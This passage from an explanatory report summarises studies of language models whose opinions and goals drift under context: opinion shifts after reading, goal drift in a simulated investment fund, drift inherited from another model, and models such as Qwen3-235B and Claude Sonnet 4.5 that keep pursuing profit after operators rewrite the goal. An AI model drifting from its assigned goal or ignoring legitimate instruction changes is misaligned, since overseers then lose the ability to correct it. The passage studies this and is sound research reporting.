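| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Grok 4 changed most after reading, by 27.2 per cent. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a view, and the results did not always match their stated views. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0 per cent of its actions but only 24.9 per cent of its stated views.

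If facts in the reading had caused a model's answers to change, removing those facts should have reduced the effect. Geng and colleagues tested this on Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 by masking the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. With 10 to 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90 per cent of its answers on a smaller set of topics after reading conservative works. This suggests that the general slant of the text caused much of the change, although the masking can miss relevant arguments that are worded differently from the survey question.

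Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied goals instead of opinions in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They told models to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, then sent them messages urging them to care about pollution. Their drift score is the fraction of the fund's money held outside shares that serve the assigned goal, so 0 means no drift. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the seven newer models stayed at or very near 0.

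The newer models did less well when they took over a fund that had already drifted from its goal under GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, in which the fund had first pursued low emissions as a temporary aim, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal after a long first phase. Many of the others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like carelessness than a new goal. The models recovered better in a second simulation, where they decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients, so the result depends a good deal on the setting.

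In another experiment, Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 steps with the goal of profit, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. Keeping an earlier goal and following legitimate instructions are different abilities, and a model can lack both. Qwen3-235B picked up another model's drift and also failed to adopt a change that its operators intended.

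The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The changes happened within a single context and did not alter the trained model, so a new conversation would normally start without them. Geng and colleagues did not test how long the shifts lasted.

No model in either study discovered that the terms of its goal were faulty and worked out what to value instead. The hedge fund's shares, profits and emissions meant the same at the end as at the beginning. The results are evidence about how goals drift under the influence of context, which is more like a person being worn down by an argument or carried along by a book than like the classical agent learning quantum physics. To study a change like the classical agent's, researchers could train a model to pursue a goal in one set of terms, give it good evidence that those terms are confused, and record how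 it reinterprets the goal. They could then show the reinterpretation to an unchanged copy of the model and to the people who set the goal, and see whether either accepts it.
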